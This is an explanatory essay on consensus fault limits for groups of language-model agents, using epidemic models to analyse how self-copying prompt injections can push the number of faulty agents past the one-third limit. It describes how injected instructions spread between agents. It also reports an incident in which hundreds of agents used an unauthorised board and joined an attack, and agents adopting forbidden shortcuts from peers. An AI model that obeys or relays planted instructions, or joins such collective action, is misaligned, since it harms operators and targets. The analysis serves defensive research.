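# Epidemic thresholds and the limit on faulty agents in consensus among language-model agents

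## Background: agreement among agents, and faults that copy themselves

A consensus protocol lets a group of computers reach a common decision by exchanging messages, even when some of them malfunction or send false messages. Replicated databases and blockchains use such protocols. Agreement is guaranteed only if the number of faulty participants stays within a fixed limit, usually a little under one third of the group.

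Developers now also assign shared tasks to groups of AI agents, and researchers have begun to apply consensus methods to these groups. The agents read one another's messages and act on them, so an attacker who compromises one agent can sometimes reach others through it. The number of faulty agents can then grow like infections in an outbreak, and whether the group can still agree depends partly on how the faults spread, which epidemic theory can model.

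### What a consensus protocol guarantees

Suppose a bank keeps its accounts on several machines so that it loses nothing when one of them breaks. All the machines must process the same deposits and withdrawals in the same order, or their records will no longer match. This would be easy if every machine worked, but it is difficult when some machines fail and keep running.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) set out the standard form of the problem of reaching agreement when some participants are faulty. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, but some of the officers, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The officers need a procedure that ensures that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and that they obey the order the commander sent if he is loyal.

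The term Byzantine fault comes from this story and refers to a participant that may behave in any way. It may fall silent, send nonsense, or follow the rules for a year and then lie. It may also tell one peer "yes" and another "no". If each participant collects the votes and takes the majority, these conflicting votes can lead two honest members to opposite results. Designers plan for such behaviour because they can't rule it out. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, gave malicious attacks and software errors as the reasons and thought both were becoming more common.

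Three participants cannot tolerate even one such fault if their messages are unsigned. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if he really did receive that order. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants act differently by sending them different orders.

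Adding a fourth participant solves the problem. In the procedure by Lamport and his co-authors, the commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays what he received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of his three values. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay faithfully, so they have the same three values and make the same choice.

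### Why the group needs at least 3f + 1 members

As a general rule, a group of n members can survive up to f faulty ones only if n is at least 3f + 1. The reason is easiest to see in protocols that collect votes, such as Castro and Liskov's PBFT. In these protocols, a participant commits to a decision once it holds matching votes from a quorum, which is a large enough set of members.

The f faulty members may never answer, so a quorum can require at most n − f votes. It must also be large enough that any two quorums share an honest member. Otherwise one quorum could approve a payment while another rejected it, even though no honest member had voted twice.

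The blog post *The threshold adversary* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019) sets out the arithmetic. Any two sets of n − f members from a group of n share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members. Up to f of those may be faulty, so at least n − 3f are honest, and guaranteeing at least one honest member requires n ≥ 3f + 1. When n = 3f + 1, a quorum is 2f + 1 members, and any two quorums share at least f + 1 members, of whom at least one is honest. An honest member does not vote for two contradictory decisions, so the two quorums cannot have approved different things.

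With four agents, f is 1 and a quorum is three. The quorums {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} share B and C, and at most one of those two is faulty. With ten agents, f is 3 and a quorum is seven. Any two quorums share at least four agents, and at most three of those four are faulty.

With a fourth faulty agent among the ten, the group can make two incompatible decisions. If the leader is faulty, it can send one proposal to three of the six honest agents and a contradictory proposal to the other three. The four faulty agents then vote for both, so each proposal gets seven votes. The four can also stay silent, which leaves the six honest agents short of the seven votes they need to decide anything. Four faulty agents can therefore break either what engineers call safety, the protection against contradictory decisions, or liveness, the protection against getting stuck.

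The share of faulty agents that a group can tolerate approaches the familiar "one third" as the group grows. A group of four can tolerate 25 per cent, and a group of ten, 30 per cent.

### When the limit is one half

A group can tolerate more faults if its members can fail only by stopping. In that case, 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f faults. Liskov (2010) explains why in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. Each decision involves f + 1 members, so any two such sets share at least one member. Because members never lie, the shared member can report what the group decided before.

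With digital signatures, three generals can cope with one traitor, because the lieutenants can compare orders and catch a commander who signed two contradictory ones. But signatures don't remove the limit on faulty members when every participant brings its own value and the group must agree on one. *Practical Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (Abraham, Devadas and colleagues, 2017) states the known bounds for this problem. Fewer than half of the members may be faulty if messages are signed and arrive within a known time. If delays have no known bound, fewer than a third may be faulty even with signatures, because the others can't tell a slow honest member from a silent faulty one. Agents that call one another over the internet may take seconds or many minutes to answer, so they are closer to the one-third case unless somebody imposes a deadline that every honest agent can meet.

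*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) relies on the one-half limit for language models. It treats a model's errors as crashes, on the ground that they are incorrect but not hostile, and so uses a majority vote among 2f + 1 agents. A wrong answer isn't really a crash in Liskov's sense, where a machine either works correctly or stops. The vote is still sound if a trusted program outside the group counts one answer from each agent and the correct agents all give the same answer, because f + 1 correct answers then outvote f wrong ones whatever caused the errors. The second condition may fail when the output is free text. Without a trusted counter, the agents have to exchange and count the votes themselves, and if one of them lies, they face the Byzantine generals problem again.

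### Language models as members of the group

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that is built on a language model, keeps a memory over many steps, makes plans, and acts through tools or messages to other agents. The tools may include a web browser, a file system or a payment service.

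The idea of a Byzantine fault applies fairly easily to language-model agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts an agent as Byzantine if it sends unreliable information to its neighbours, whether by mistake or because an adversary is manipulating it, since the other agents cannot tell the difference.

It is less clear that honest language-model agents execute the algorithm exactly, as classical proofs assume. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a starting number and had the agents try to agree on one of those numbers by talking. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models tested reached it in 67.4 per cent of runs and the smaller in 15.8 per cent, and groups of sixteen did worse than groups of four. Adding between one and four Byzantine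 agents to eight honest ones made agreement rarer still, mostly because the groups ran out of time; they seldom settled on a corrupted value.

Both models were small (8 and 14 billion parameters), so the percentages are weak evidence about today's strongest systems. The experiment suggests having ordinary code count the votes and using the agents only to decide how to vote. Berdoz and colleagues also set the number of Byzantine agents before each run and kept it constant. This is the normal way to test a consensus method, but it leaves out the possibility that a faulty agent makes others faulty.

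### Instructions that tell their reader to repeat them

Recruitment is possible because the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents or messages the agent has fetched all reach the language model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell a command from material it should only read. In a prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction where the agent will read it, and the agent obeys it as if it came from its owner. Chu stresses that the attacker needs little access. The attacker can put the text in a web page, an email or a database record that the agent will open during its work, without touching the conversation between the user and the agent.

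An ordinary prompt injection affects only the agent that reads it. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, described an injection that spreads because it also tells the agent to pass the instruction on to the next agent. They compare it to a computer virus. An agent that never reads anything from outside can still get the instruction from another agent that does. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that such attacks exploit instruction following, the ability that makes agents useful, and concludes that no patch removes the weakness. Even if that is right, an imperfect defence can still stop an outbreak, which dies out if each infected agent passes the instruction to fewer than one other, on average, before somebody cleans it up. Epidemiologists call that average the reproduction number.

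Signatures don't stop an infection from spreading between agents. A compromised agent sends its messages through its normal channel and under its own name, as Chu notes, so the recipient can verify the sender and still be infected. PBFT uses cryptography to stop an attacker from impersonating an honest participant, but an attacker who has taken over the participant doesn't need to impersonate it.

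An infection that spreads between agents can quickly exceed the limit on faulty agents. Suppose one agent in a group of ten is infected, each infected agent converts one clean agent in every round of messages, and no agent recovers. The number of infected agents doubles each round and reaches four after two rounds, past the limit of three. In a group of 1,000 agents, it passes the limit of 333 in the ninth round, when it rises from 256 to 512. A group a hundred times larger takes only seven more rounds to pass its limit. Real agents resist some attempts and recover from others, and experimenters have measured how often, using images, chat messages, emails and, in *AgentWorm* (2026), whole ecosystems of connected agents.

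The first fault need not come from an attacker either. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inventing an unsafe strategy from adopting one that another agent supplies. An agent that almost never invents a forbidden shortcut may still take one when another agent's messages present it as work already under way. The paper's motivating case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wu and colleagues note that the agents might have found the board independently, or through something in their common instructions, so the case does not establish that one agent infected the next. It does show that hundreds of agents can go wrong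 together, which can exceed a fault limit whatever the cause.

### An assumption that the protocol does not check

Every guarantee described above depends on the assumption that at most f participants are faulty. Whether this is true depends on conditions outside the protocol, such as how hard the machines are to break into, who runs them, and what the agents read. Decentralized Thoughts presents the limit as a modelling choice that theorists make because there is very little anyone can do against an unlimited adversary.

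The protocol does not count its faulty members, and no step could do so reliably, because a Byzantine participant can appear to its peers to be working correctly. Liskov sums up the principle behind PBFT as "we can trust the group but not the individuals", and that trust is justified only while the number of faulty members stays within the limit. If a fourth agent out of ten is compromised, messages still carry valid signatures, quorums still form, and the protocol gives no warning. In the split decision described earlier, the honest agents on each side hold seven matching votes, the same evidence they would have if the limit had held.

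Castro and Liskov explicitly assumed that participants fail independently. To make that true under attack, they told operators to run different software on each machine, with a different administrator and a different root password. Theorists have also varied their assumptions about which participants can be corrupted. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) lists, among the modelling choices, whether the adversary is fixed or mobile, meaning whether the set of corrupted participants can change over time. Even with a mobile adversary, the theorist sets a cap on corrupted participants in advance.

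When an instruction can copy itself between agents, the number of faulty agents at a given moment depends on how many others each agent talks to, how often a message infects its reader, and how quickly an infected agent recovers. A designer can still build a protocol for ten agents that tolerates three faulty ones (f = 3), but this doesn't prevent a fourth from becoming infected.

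## What the fault limit assumes about time and independence

The assumption that at most f of n members are faulty is incomplete until the designer specifies the period for counting faults. It has three common interpretations, and a spreading infection threatens each one differently.

On the narrowest reading of the fault limit, the attacker picks up to f members, and those members stay faulty until the run ends. Pan and Potop-Butucaru note in *Mobile Byzantine Agreement in a Trusted World* that the classical results assume this, including the one-third limit of Lamport and his co-authors. A designer may instead allow members to fail and recover, and limit either how many are faulty at the same time or how many become faulty over the whole run, including those that have since recovered.

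Suppose an attacker infects a different one of ten agents every Monday and the operator cleans it every Friday. Only one agent is ever faulty at a time, but after ten weeks every agent has been faulty. Sousa, Neves and colleagues (2006), in *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, count simultaneous failures, and note that this equals the total number of failures if failed members never recover.

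The limit a designer needs depends on whether cleaning an agent undoes the damage, and often it doesn't. Suppose a group splits a signing key into ten shares, one per agent, so that any four reveal the key. An attacker who reads a new share each week has the key in the fourth week, even if the operator cleans each agent the next day, because the attacker still knows the shares. Secrecy therefore needs a limit on the total number of agents compromised over time, unless the group keeps replacing the shares so that old ones become useless. An agent that holds a password in its memory has the same problem, because a reset does not change the password.

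Signed votes can also remain valid after an agent is reset. Suppose a group of four agents tolerates one fault and needs three votes to decide. An attacker compromises the leader, A, which sends C a proposal for one payment and D a proposal for a contradictory one, and signs votes for both. The operator then cleans A, and the attacker compromises B, which also signs votes for both. C and D are honest, and each votes only for the payment proposed to it. Both payments now have three valid signatures, although only one agent was faulty at any moment. To prevent this, the limit must count every agent that becomes faulty while votes on the same decision are still valid.

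### Faults that move from machine to machine

*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) models faults as a virus or worm moving through a network. In every round, an attacker with unlimited computing power injects viruses at a certain rate, and the defenders detect infected machines at the same rate. At most a constant fraction of the machines can be infected in any one round, but every machine may be infected at some point. The paper shows that the machines can still compute correctly if they use extra redundancy, which grows polynomially.

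They considered it reasonable in practice to assume that detection keeps pace with infection. For language-model agents this assumption should be tested, since a harmful instruction may look like an ordinary message. The model's attacker also spreads differently from a virus, adding infections at a constant rate however many machines are already infected. A prompt that copies itself causes more new infections the more agents carry it, so a cleaning rate that is sufficient at the start of an outbreak may be far too slow later.

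Later papers treat the fault as a "malicious agent" (unrelated to language-model agents) that moves from one host to another, so the number of faulty members never exceeds the limit. A self-copying prompt, however, stays in its old host when it reaches a new one. These papers are still useful for agent groups because they show how much trouble a member can cause just after it has been cleaned.

### What a recently cleaned member costs

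The papers divide time into rounds, and in each round every member sends messages, receives them and computes. They call a member "cured" if it was faulty in the previous round but no longer is. Its program is intact, because the papers assume that each member's program and identity are stored in tamper-proof memory. Its working memory may contain anything the attacker left there.

*Tight Bound on Mobile Byzantine Agreement* (Bonnet, Défago and colleagues, 2014) compares its model with three earlier ones from Buhrman and co-authors, Garay, and Sasaki and co-authors. The models differ in when a fault moves and in what a cured member knows. The last column of the table gives the largest f that satisfies each condition when n is 100.

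| Model | When a fault moves | What a cured member does | Condition | Faults tolerated among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhrman | Along with a message | Knows that it was faulty | n > 3f | 33 |
| Garay | Between rounds | Knows that it was faulty and can stay silent for a round | n > 4f | 24 |
| Bonnet and colleagues | Between rounds | Does not know; may send a wrong message, but the same one to everybody | n > 5f | 19 |
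| Sasaki | Between rounds | Does not know; sends messages the attacker prepared | n > 6f | 16 |

Three of these conditions are tight, meaning that agreement is possible when they hold and impossible otherwise. The literature on Garay's model is less consistent. Garay's algorithm needed n > 6f, and a later one by Banu and co-authors needed only n > 4f. Bonnet and colleagues listed as an open question whether fewer members would be enough, while Pan and Potop-Butucaru treat 4f + 1 as the necessary number.

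Bonnet and colleagues' proof that five members, A to E, cannot tolerate one moving fault shows how that fault can have the effect of two. Suppose the fault alternates between A and B, while C, D and E all start with the value 0 and so must decide 0. In every round after the start, one of A and B is faulty and the other is cured, with working memory that the attacker has filled. Both can therefore behave exactly like honest members that started with 1. Suppose instead that the fault alternates between C and D, and that A, B and E start with 1 and must decide 1. C and D can then imitate honest members that started with 0.

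Finally, suppose E is faulty throughout. A and B are honest and hold 1, and C and D are honest and hold 0. E acts towards A and B as if it held 1, and towards C and D as if it held 0. C and D receive the same messages as when A and B were the unreliable pair, so they decide 0. A and B receive the same messages as when C and D were unreliable, so they decide 1. A cleverer deterministic algorithm would not prevent this split, because the members have no information that distinguishes the cases.

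Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, explain the differences between the models with one formula. It applies to approximate agreement, in which the members' numbers only have to end up close together, and to algorithms that discard outlying values and average the rest. Such an algorithm works if n > 3a + 2s + b, where a is the number of members that may tell different peers different things, s is the number that send everybody the same wrong value, and b is the number whose failure is obvious to all, for example because they are silent. In each round, up to f members are faulty and count towards a. Up to f more are cured, and these count towards b in Garay's model, s in the model of Bonnet and colleagues, and a in Sasaki's. The algorithm therefore works if n exceeds 4f, 5f and 6f respectively.

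The formula also shows that the penalty is severe only if faults move quickly. Suppose 30 of 100 agents are infected and the operator cleaned three others in the last round. The sum is 93 if the cleaned agents stay silent, 96 if they unknowingly send a consistent wrong value, and 99 if they send whatever the attacker prepared. All three are below 100, so the group can tolerate 30 infected agents, compared with the 16 to 24 in the table. An infection that lasts many rounds therefore brings the tolerated share back towards one third. (The same slow recovery makes it harder to keep the infected share down in the first place.)

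Other algorithms and tasks have different requirements. *An Improved Approximate Consensus Algorithm in the Presence of Mobile Faults* (2017) gives an algorithm for Garay's model that needs only 7f/2 members, rounded up, plus one, or 99 members for 28 faults. *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2023) studies a simpler task, getting one sender's message to every correct member, and proves that this is possible in one of its models exactly when n > 5f.

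Exact agreement under moving faults also requires at least one member to stay uncorrupted for a number of rounds proportional to n. The algorithms of Pan and Potop-Butucaru need 3n rounds, or 300 for a group of 100. If each clean agent has a one per cent chance of infection in each round, independently of the others, about five of the 100 agents on average will stay clean for 300 rounds. At ten per cent, practically none will. The members also have to decide again at the end of every round, because a cured member may have lost the decision.

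Pan and Potop-Butucaru lower the required number of members by giving each one a tamper-proof counter. The counter attaches a certificate and the next number to every outgoing message, and never reuses a number. A faulty member therefore cannot tell different peers different things without being detected. This reduces the requirement from 4f + 1 to 3f + 1 in Garay's model and from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1 in Buhrman's. The counter is promising for language-model agents because ordinary software can run it outside the model. An instruction that takes over the model would not control the counter unless the agent's tools could reach it.

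### When a run outlasts its assumption

A fault limit that holds at the start of a run may be exceeded if the system runs for long enough. Sousa and colleagues compare the execution time, which is how long a run takes, with the exhaustion time, which is how long it takes from the start of the run for more members to be faulty than the protocol assumed. They call a system exhaustion-safe if every possible run ends before its exhaustion time. A system without this property may still work, even after the limit is exceeded, but this is not guaranteed.

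In the background example of ten agents, the number of infected agents passed the limit of three after two rounds. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, recall that exact agreement with f faulty members takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages. For f = 3 that is at least four rounds, so the assumption that no more than three agents are faulty fails before the protocol is guaranteed to finish.

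Sousa and colleagues prove that a fully asynchronous system, one with no bound on how long messages or computations take, cannot be guaranteed to stay within its fault limit. If an attacker can exceed the limit within some fixed time, a run may last longer than that. This result is separate from Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's earlier proof that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one member may crash, and it applies even to systems that don't need consensus. It also applies to a system whose messages always arrive on time but which is meant to run indefinitely, such as a server or a standing team of agents, so deadlines alone are not enough for such a system. Deadlines also give the attacker a new target, since slowing a machine down can break the assumption that messages and computations finish on time.

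Sousa and colleagues want designers to forecast the largest number of failures in any run and to build for that number. This is easier if failures are independent. If each of ten agents has a ten per cent chance of failing during a run, four or more fail together in about 1.3 per cent of runs. If the ten agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, and the same text makes all of them fail, that probability could be as high as ten per cent. When an infection spreads, one agent's failure makes the next more likely, so the forecast has to come from a model of the spread.

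The usual remedy is proactive recovery, in which the operator restarts every member from a clean copy on a schedule, whether or not anybody suspects it. Sousa (2007), in *Proactive Resilience*, identifies four ways in which this can fail:

- The attacker corrupts members faster than the schedule restarts them.
- The attacker delays the restarts.
- The attacker tampers with the clocks that the schedule relies on.
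- The restarts themselves take members offline and leave the group too small.

Sousa deals with the last three by adding a small subsystem that keeps strict time and triggers the restarts, while the rest of the system can be arbitrarily slow. No design can remove the first, because it concerns the attacker's strength, though differences between the machines can make the attacker's work harder. Sousa's prototype, which stored a secret in shares, could tolerate any number of successful intrusions as long as they came no faster than one per second, so its guarantee already depended on the rate of infection.

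Members that are restarting also use up part of the fault allowance. If f members may become faulty between recoveries and k restart at the same time, Sousa shows that the group needs at least 3f + 2k + 1 members to remain available. This follows from the quorum arithmetic in the background section. A quorum can wait for at most n − f − k votes, since the other members may be faulty or restarting. Two such quorums share at least n − 2f − 2k members. Up to f of those may be faulty, so n must be at least 3f + 2k + 1 to guarantee that the quorums share an honest member. A restarting member thus raises the required group size by as much as a crashed one. *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults* cites the matching condition, n > 3f + 2t, for fixed groups in which f members lie and t only stop.

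With one fault and one restart at a time, the group needs six members instead of the four required by the classical rule. In Sousa's simulations, earlier designs with only 3f + 1 members were unavailable for long periods when the attacker was about as strong as the designers had assumed or when restarts were slow. Restart time matters for language-model agents because they may have to rebuild their working memory from trusted records. Suppose each of 100 agents restarts once an hour. If a restart takes one minute, at least two agents must sometimes restart at the same time, and the group tolerates 31 faults. If it takes ten minutes, at least 17 must sometimes do so, and the group tolerates only 21.

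### What protocols for language-model agents assume

Researchers who adapt consensus to language models have mostly kept the fixed-set reading of the fault limit. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer a question independently and evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria. The system then takes the geometric median of the scores, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which a minority of extreme scores cannot move very far. Jo and Park assume that every agent is either honest or Byzantine, that most workers and most evaluators are honest, and that messages arrive within a known time.

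In their tests, faulty workers inserted advertisements and altered numbers, and faulty evaluators gave those workers full marks. These faults could lower the quality of the chosen answer, but they could not make an honest agent faulty. The design blocks one route for infection by keeping workers from reading one another's answers, but every evaluator reads every answer. One answer containing an effective self-copying instruction could reach all the evaluators in a single step, and the honest majority that the median depends on might be gone before the scores were combined.

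*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes the Self-Anchored Consensus method, which assumes a fixed communication network in which no agent outside the Byzantine set has more than F Byzantine neighbours. An agent counts as Byzantine if it deviates in any round, so the limit covers all neighbours that deviate at any point in the run. However, according to the paper, agents that merely make mistakes may correct themselves. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards up to F of those that score below its own, and revises its answer in light of the rest.

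One test used four honest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversarial agents on competition mathematics. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents had the right answer on 93.3 per cent of the problems. An earlier method, which relied on agents' self-reported confidence, reached only 10 per cent because the adversaries always claimed full confidence. The tests covered only groups of seven and nine, one type of adversarial behaviour, and single answers without tools. The method also shares a weakness with DecentLLMs, since an agent has to read a neighbour's answer to score it. Discarding the answer afterwards protects the revision but does not protect the agent from what it has already read.

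The method with self-reported confidence comes from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), which reports that language-model agents often exceed the one-third limit. In groups of seven solving school mathematics problems, the agents maintained consensus in most network layouts even when six of the seven were malicious. This doesn't refute the classical limit, which concerns the worst possible attacker, because an experiment tests only the attackers the researchers wrote. The collapse to 10 per cent when the adversaries exaggerated their confidence shows how much the choice of attacker matters. The mathematical task also helps, because an agent that can work out the answer alone has a reason to ignore a wrong majority, which it lacks when the group has to choose between two equally good options.

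### Agreement that fails below one third

Other experiments show the opposite problem, with agents failing to agree even though the faulty share is within the limit. Anand and Pappas gave 15 honest agents starting numbers and asked them to agree on an integer between 0 and 50. They added between zero and nine Byzantine agents, some pushing the numbers up and others down. Every agent could see all proposals from the previous round. With 15 honest agents, the classical condition allows up to seven Byzantine ones.

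With no Byzantine agents, the groups agreed in 70, 80 and 90 per cent of runs when they had 10, 20 and 30 rounds. With two Byzantine agents among 17 (12 per cent), they agreed in 40, 70 and 20 per cent. With six among 21 (29 per cent), they never agreed. Each setting had only ten runs, so the figures for two Byzantine agents are very noisy, but 30 failures out of 30 with six are unlikely to be due to chance. The model was Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and larger models might do better.

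Anand and Pappas then added a few lines of classical code to filter the proposals before an honest agent saw them. The code removed the B highest and the B lowest, where B was the number of Byzantine agents. Agreement rose to about 100 per cent. It stayed at 100 per cent when the code always removed six from each end, although only zero, two or four Byzantine agents were present, so the defender needs only an upper bound on their number. The filter worked even beyond the theoretical limit. Anand and Pappas attribute this to their attackers' crude tactic of making extreme proposals, and warn that an attacker who stayed within the honest agents' range could get past the filter.

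In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, groups often failed to agree even without an adversary. Byzantine agents made agreement rarer, although they had to send everyone the same message and so lacked the ability that makes the one-third limit necessary. The stopping rule was partly responsible, because a run ended before the 50-round limit only if two thirds of all agents voted to stop. If four Byzantine agents in a group of twelve refused, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop, so a single hesitant agent could prolong the run to the limit. Agreement also fell from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent in groups with no Byzantine agents when the prompt for the larger model mentioned that such agents might exist.

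The set of faulty agents was fixed in both experiments, so a spreading infection can't explain the failures. The honest agents did not follow a rule that would have produced agreement. Classical proofs apply only if such agents are counted as faulty, so malfunctioning and infected agents count toward the same limit. If ten of 100 agents can't follow the procedure, the group exceeds its limit of 33 when 24 others become infected.

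### Guarantees that depend on a rate

Chu argues in the 2026 survey that Byzantine fault tolerance assumes a fixed and known number of faulty agents, so the classical guarantees do not apply when an infection keeps changing that number. This is a fair criticism of a protocol that assumes a fixed faulty set and never restarts any member, but it is too broad as a general claim. The designer needs only an upper limit on the number of faulty agents, and the faulty set has not had to be fixed since Ostrovsky and Yung's 1991 paper. Buhrman's model, where faults travel with messages much as viruses do, needs no more members than the classical case.

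The guarantee holds only if infections are slow enough, and recoveries fast enough, that no more than f members are faulty during the period that matters. An operator can try to meet this condition with faster resets, fewer contacts or shorter runs.

Chu's objection still partly holds, because a condition on rates gives a weaker assurance than a fixed limit. When infection is random, there is usually a small probability that a run will have more than f infected agents at once. Such a system is not exhaustion-safe as Sousa and colleagues define it, because they require every run to stay within the limit. The designer can only aim for a high probability of staying within it, by keeping the usual number of infected agents well below f.

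Current protocols for language-model agents do little to meet such a condition. DecentLLMs records answers and scores that an operator could later use to change which agents take part, and Self-Anchored Consensus has no step that resets an agent. If nobody cleans the infected agents, their number cannot fall, and a longer run gives the infection more time to exceed the limit.

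## Epidemic models and the threshold for spread

Epidemic models sort a population into groups, such as infected and clean, and describe how quickly members move between them. The three basic models differ in what happens after infection. In the SI model, a susceptible member becomes infected and stays infected, like an agent that nobody ever cleans. In the SIS model, the member recovers and becomes susceptible again, like an agent that its operator resets but leaves as vulnerable as before. In the SIR model, the member recovers and is immune, like an agent that its operator also patches so that the same instruction no longer works.

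All three models use a transmission rate, β, which is the number of new infections that one infected agent causes per hour when all the others are clean. SIS and SIR also use a recovery rate, γ, at which infected agents become clean. In the examples below, β is 0.5 per hour, so an infected agent infects another every two hours on average at the start of an outbreak. γ is 0.25 per hour, so an infection lasts four hours on average.

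### Agents that nobody cleans

Let i be the infected share of the group. As i rises, more of the infected agents' messages go to agents that are already infected, where they change nothing. Only a fraction 1 − i of the messages reach clean agents, so each infected agent causes β(1 − i) new infections per hour. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

di/dt = βi(1 − i).

Growth is slow at first because few agents are infected, fastest when half are, and slow again when few clean agents remain. The ratio of infected to clean agents rises by the same factor every hour (e^β, or about 1.65 in the example). So if one agent in 1,000 is infected at the start, the infection reaches a third of the group after 12.4 hours, half after 13.8 hours and 99 per cent after 23 hours.

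Making a group larger only slightly delays its infection. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) modelled agents that chat in random pairs. They calculated that if every attempt at infection succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds of chat than infecting a million.

Making agents harder to infect lowers β and slows the spread, but in this model every agent still ends up infected unless β is zero.

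### Agents that the operator resets

Adding recovery gives the SIS model. Infected agents become clean at the rate γ, so the equation gains a second term:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi.

Whether the infection grows depends on the basic reproduction number, R0, which is β divided by γ. An infected agent causes β infections per hour among clean agents and stays infected for 1/γ hours on average, so R0 is the number of infections it causes before it recovers, as long as nearly everyone else is clean. In the example, it causes half an infection per hour for four hours, so R0 is 2. Substituting R0 into the equation gives

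di/dt = γi[R0(1 − i) − 1].

When a share i of the group is already infected, an infected agent infects R0(1 − i) others before it recovers. If this number is more than one, each infected agent more than replaces itself, so the infected share grows. If it is less than one, the share shrinks.

When the attacker has infected only one agent in a large group, i is close to zero, so the term is close to R0. The infection therefore grows if R0 is above one and dies out if R0 is below one. In the example, the number of infected agents doubles about every 2.8 hours at first. An infection with R0 above one can still die out by chance while only a few agents carry it.

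Below the threshold, the first agent infects R0 others on average, they infect R0² between them, and so on, so the expected size of the outbreak is 1 + R0 + R0² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R0). An outbreak reaches two agents on average, including the first, when R0 is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Wu and colleagues give a version of this formula for groups that contain several kinds of model. In the SIS equation, an R0 below one also makes the infected share fall to zero from any starting level, even if the attacker begins by infecting half the group.

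Above the threshold, the share stops growing when R0(1 − i) equals one, which gives the endemic share:

i = 1 − 1/R0.

For an R0 of 2, the endemic share is 50 per cent. At that level, half of an infected agent's attempts reach agents that are already infected, so it infects one clean agent instead of two before it recovers. If the share rises or falls, it returns to 50 per cent, because each infected agent causes less than one new infection above that level and more than one below it.

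In the endemic state, the infected share stays steady while individual agents keep recovering and being reinfected. In the example, an agent is on average infected for four hours and then clean for four hours, so it catches the infection about three times a day. Half the group is infected at any moment, but after a few days almost every agent has been infected at least once. Under the two limits distinguished in the previous section, the same outbreak would therefore count as half the group if the limit is on simultaneous faults, but almost the whole group if it is on total faults.

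### What determines R0 for an agent

For a group of similar agents, Wu and colleagues write R0 as the number of handoffs an infected agent makes before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that the recipient adopts the harmful instruction. If an agent hands work to eight others before its reset and has a 25 per cent chance of infecting each, R0 is 2. Halving the number of handoffs, the chance of adoption or the time before the reset would lower R0 to 1.

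An attack success rate is therefore not enough to predict an outbreak. An instruction that works 90 per cent of the time dies out if each infected agent passes it to only one other, while one that works 20 per cent of the time spreads if each passes it to ten. Wu and colleagues warn that a benchmark that tests a single handoff doesn't directly give R0, which also depends on how the agents are deployed.

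Contacts may also increase with the size of the group. If all agents read one shared channel, an infected agent can reach every other agent, so R0 rises as the group grows, but if each agent talks only to a fixed number of colleagues, R0 stays roughly the same. In a channel with ten readers, R0 exceeds one if each reader has more than a one in ten chance of becoming infected. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* uses published injection rates to estimate that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through such a channel, even if the agents run on the frontier model that best resisted injection in one benchmark.

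### Agents that the operator resets and patches

In the SIR model, agents that recover are immune, so the equations need a separate share for the susceptible agents, s, and one for the recovered agents, r:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi.

The threshold at the start is the same as in SIS, since nearly everyone is susceptible and each infected agent causes R0 new infections. Later, an infected agent causes only R0 × s new infections, and s can only fall. The infected share peaks when R0 × s equals one, with a fraction 1/R0 of the group still susceptible.

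The size of the peak follows from dividing the second equation by the first, which removes time:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0·s).

Integrating this from a start at which almost everyone is susceptible (s = 1, i = 0) gives i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R0, where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting s to 1/R0 gives the peak share:

peak = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0.

For an R0 of 2, this is 1 − 1.693/2, or about 15 per cent. The outbreak is far from over at that point, because the infected agents go on infecting others, although not fast enough to replace themselves. It ends when i returns to zero. Setting i to zero in the same formula, and writing z for the share of agents ever infected (1 − s), gives the final-size equation:

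z = 1 − exp(−R0·z).

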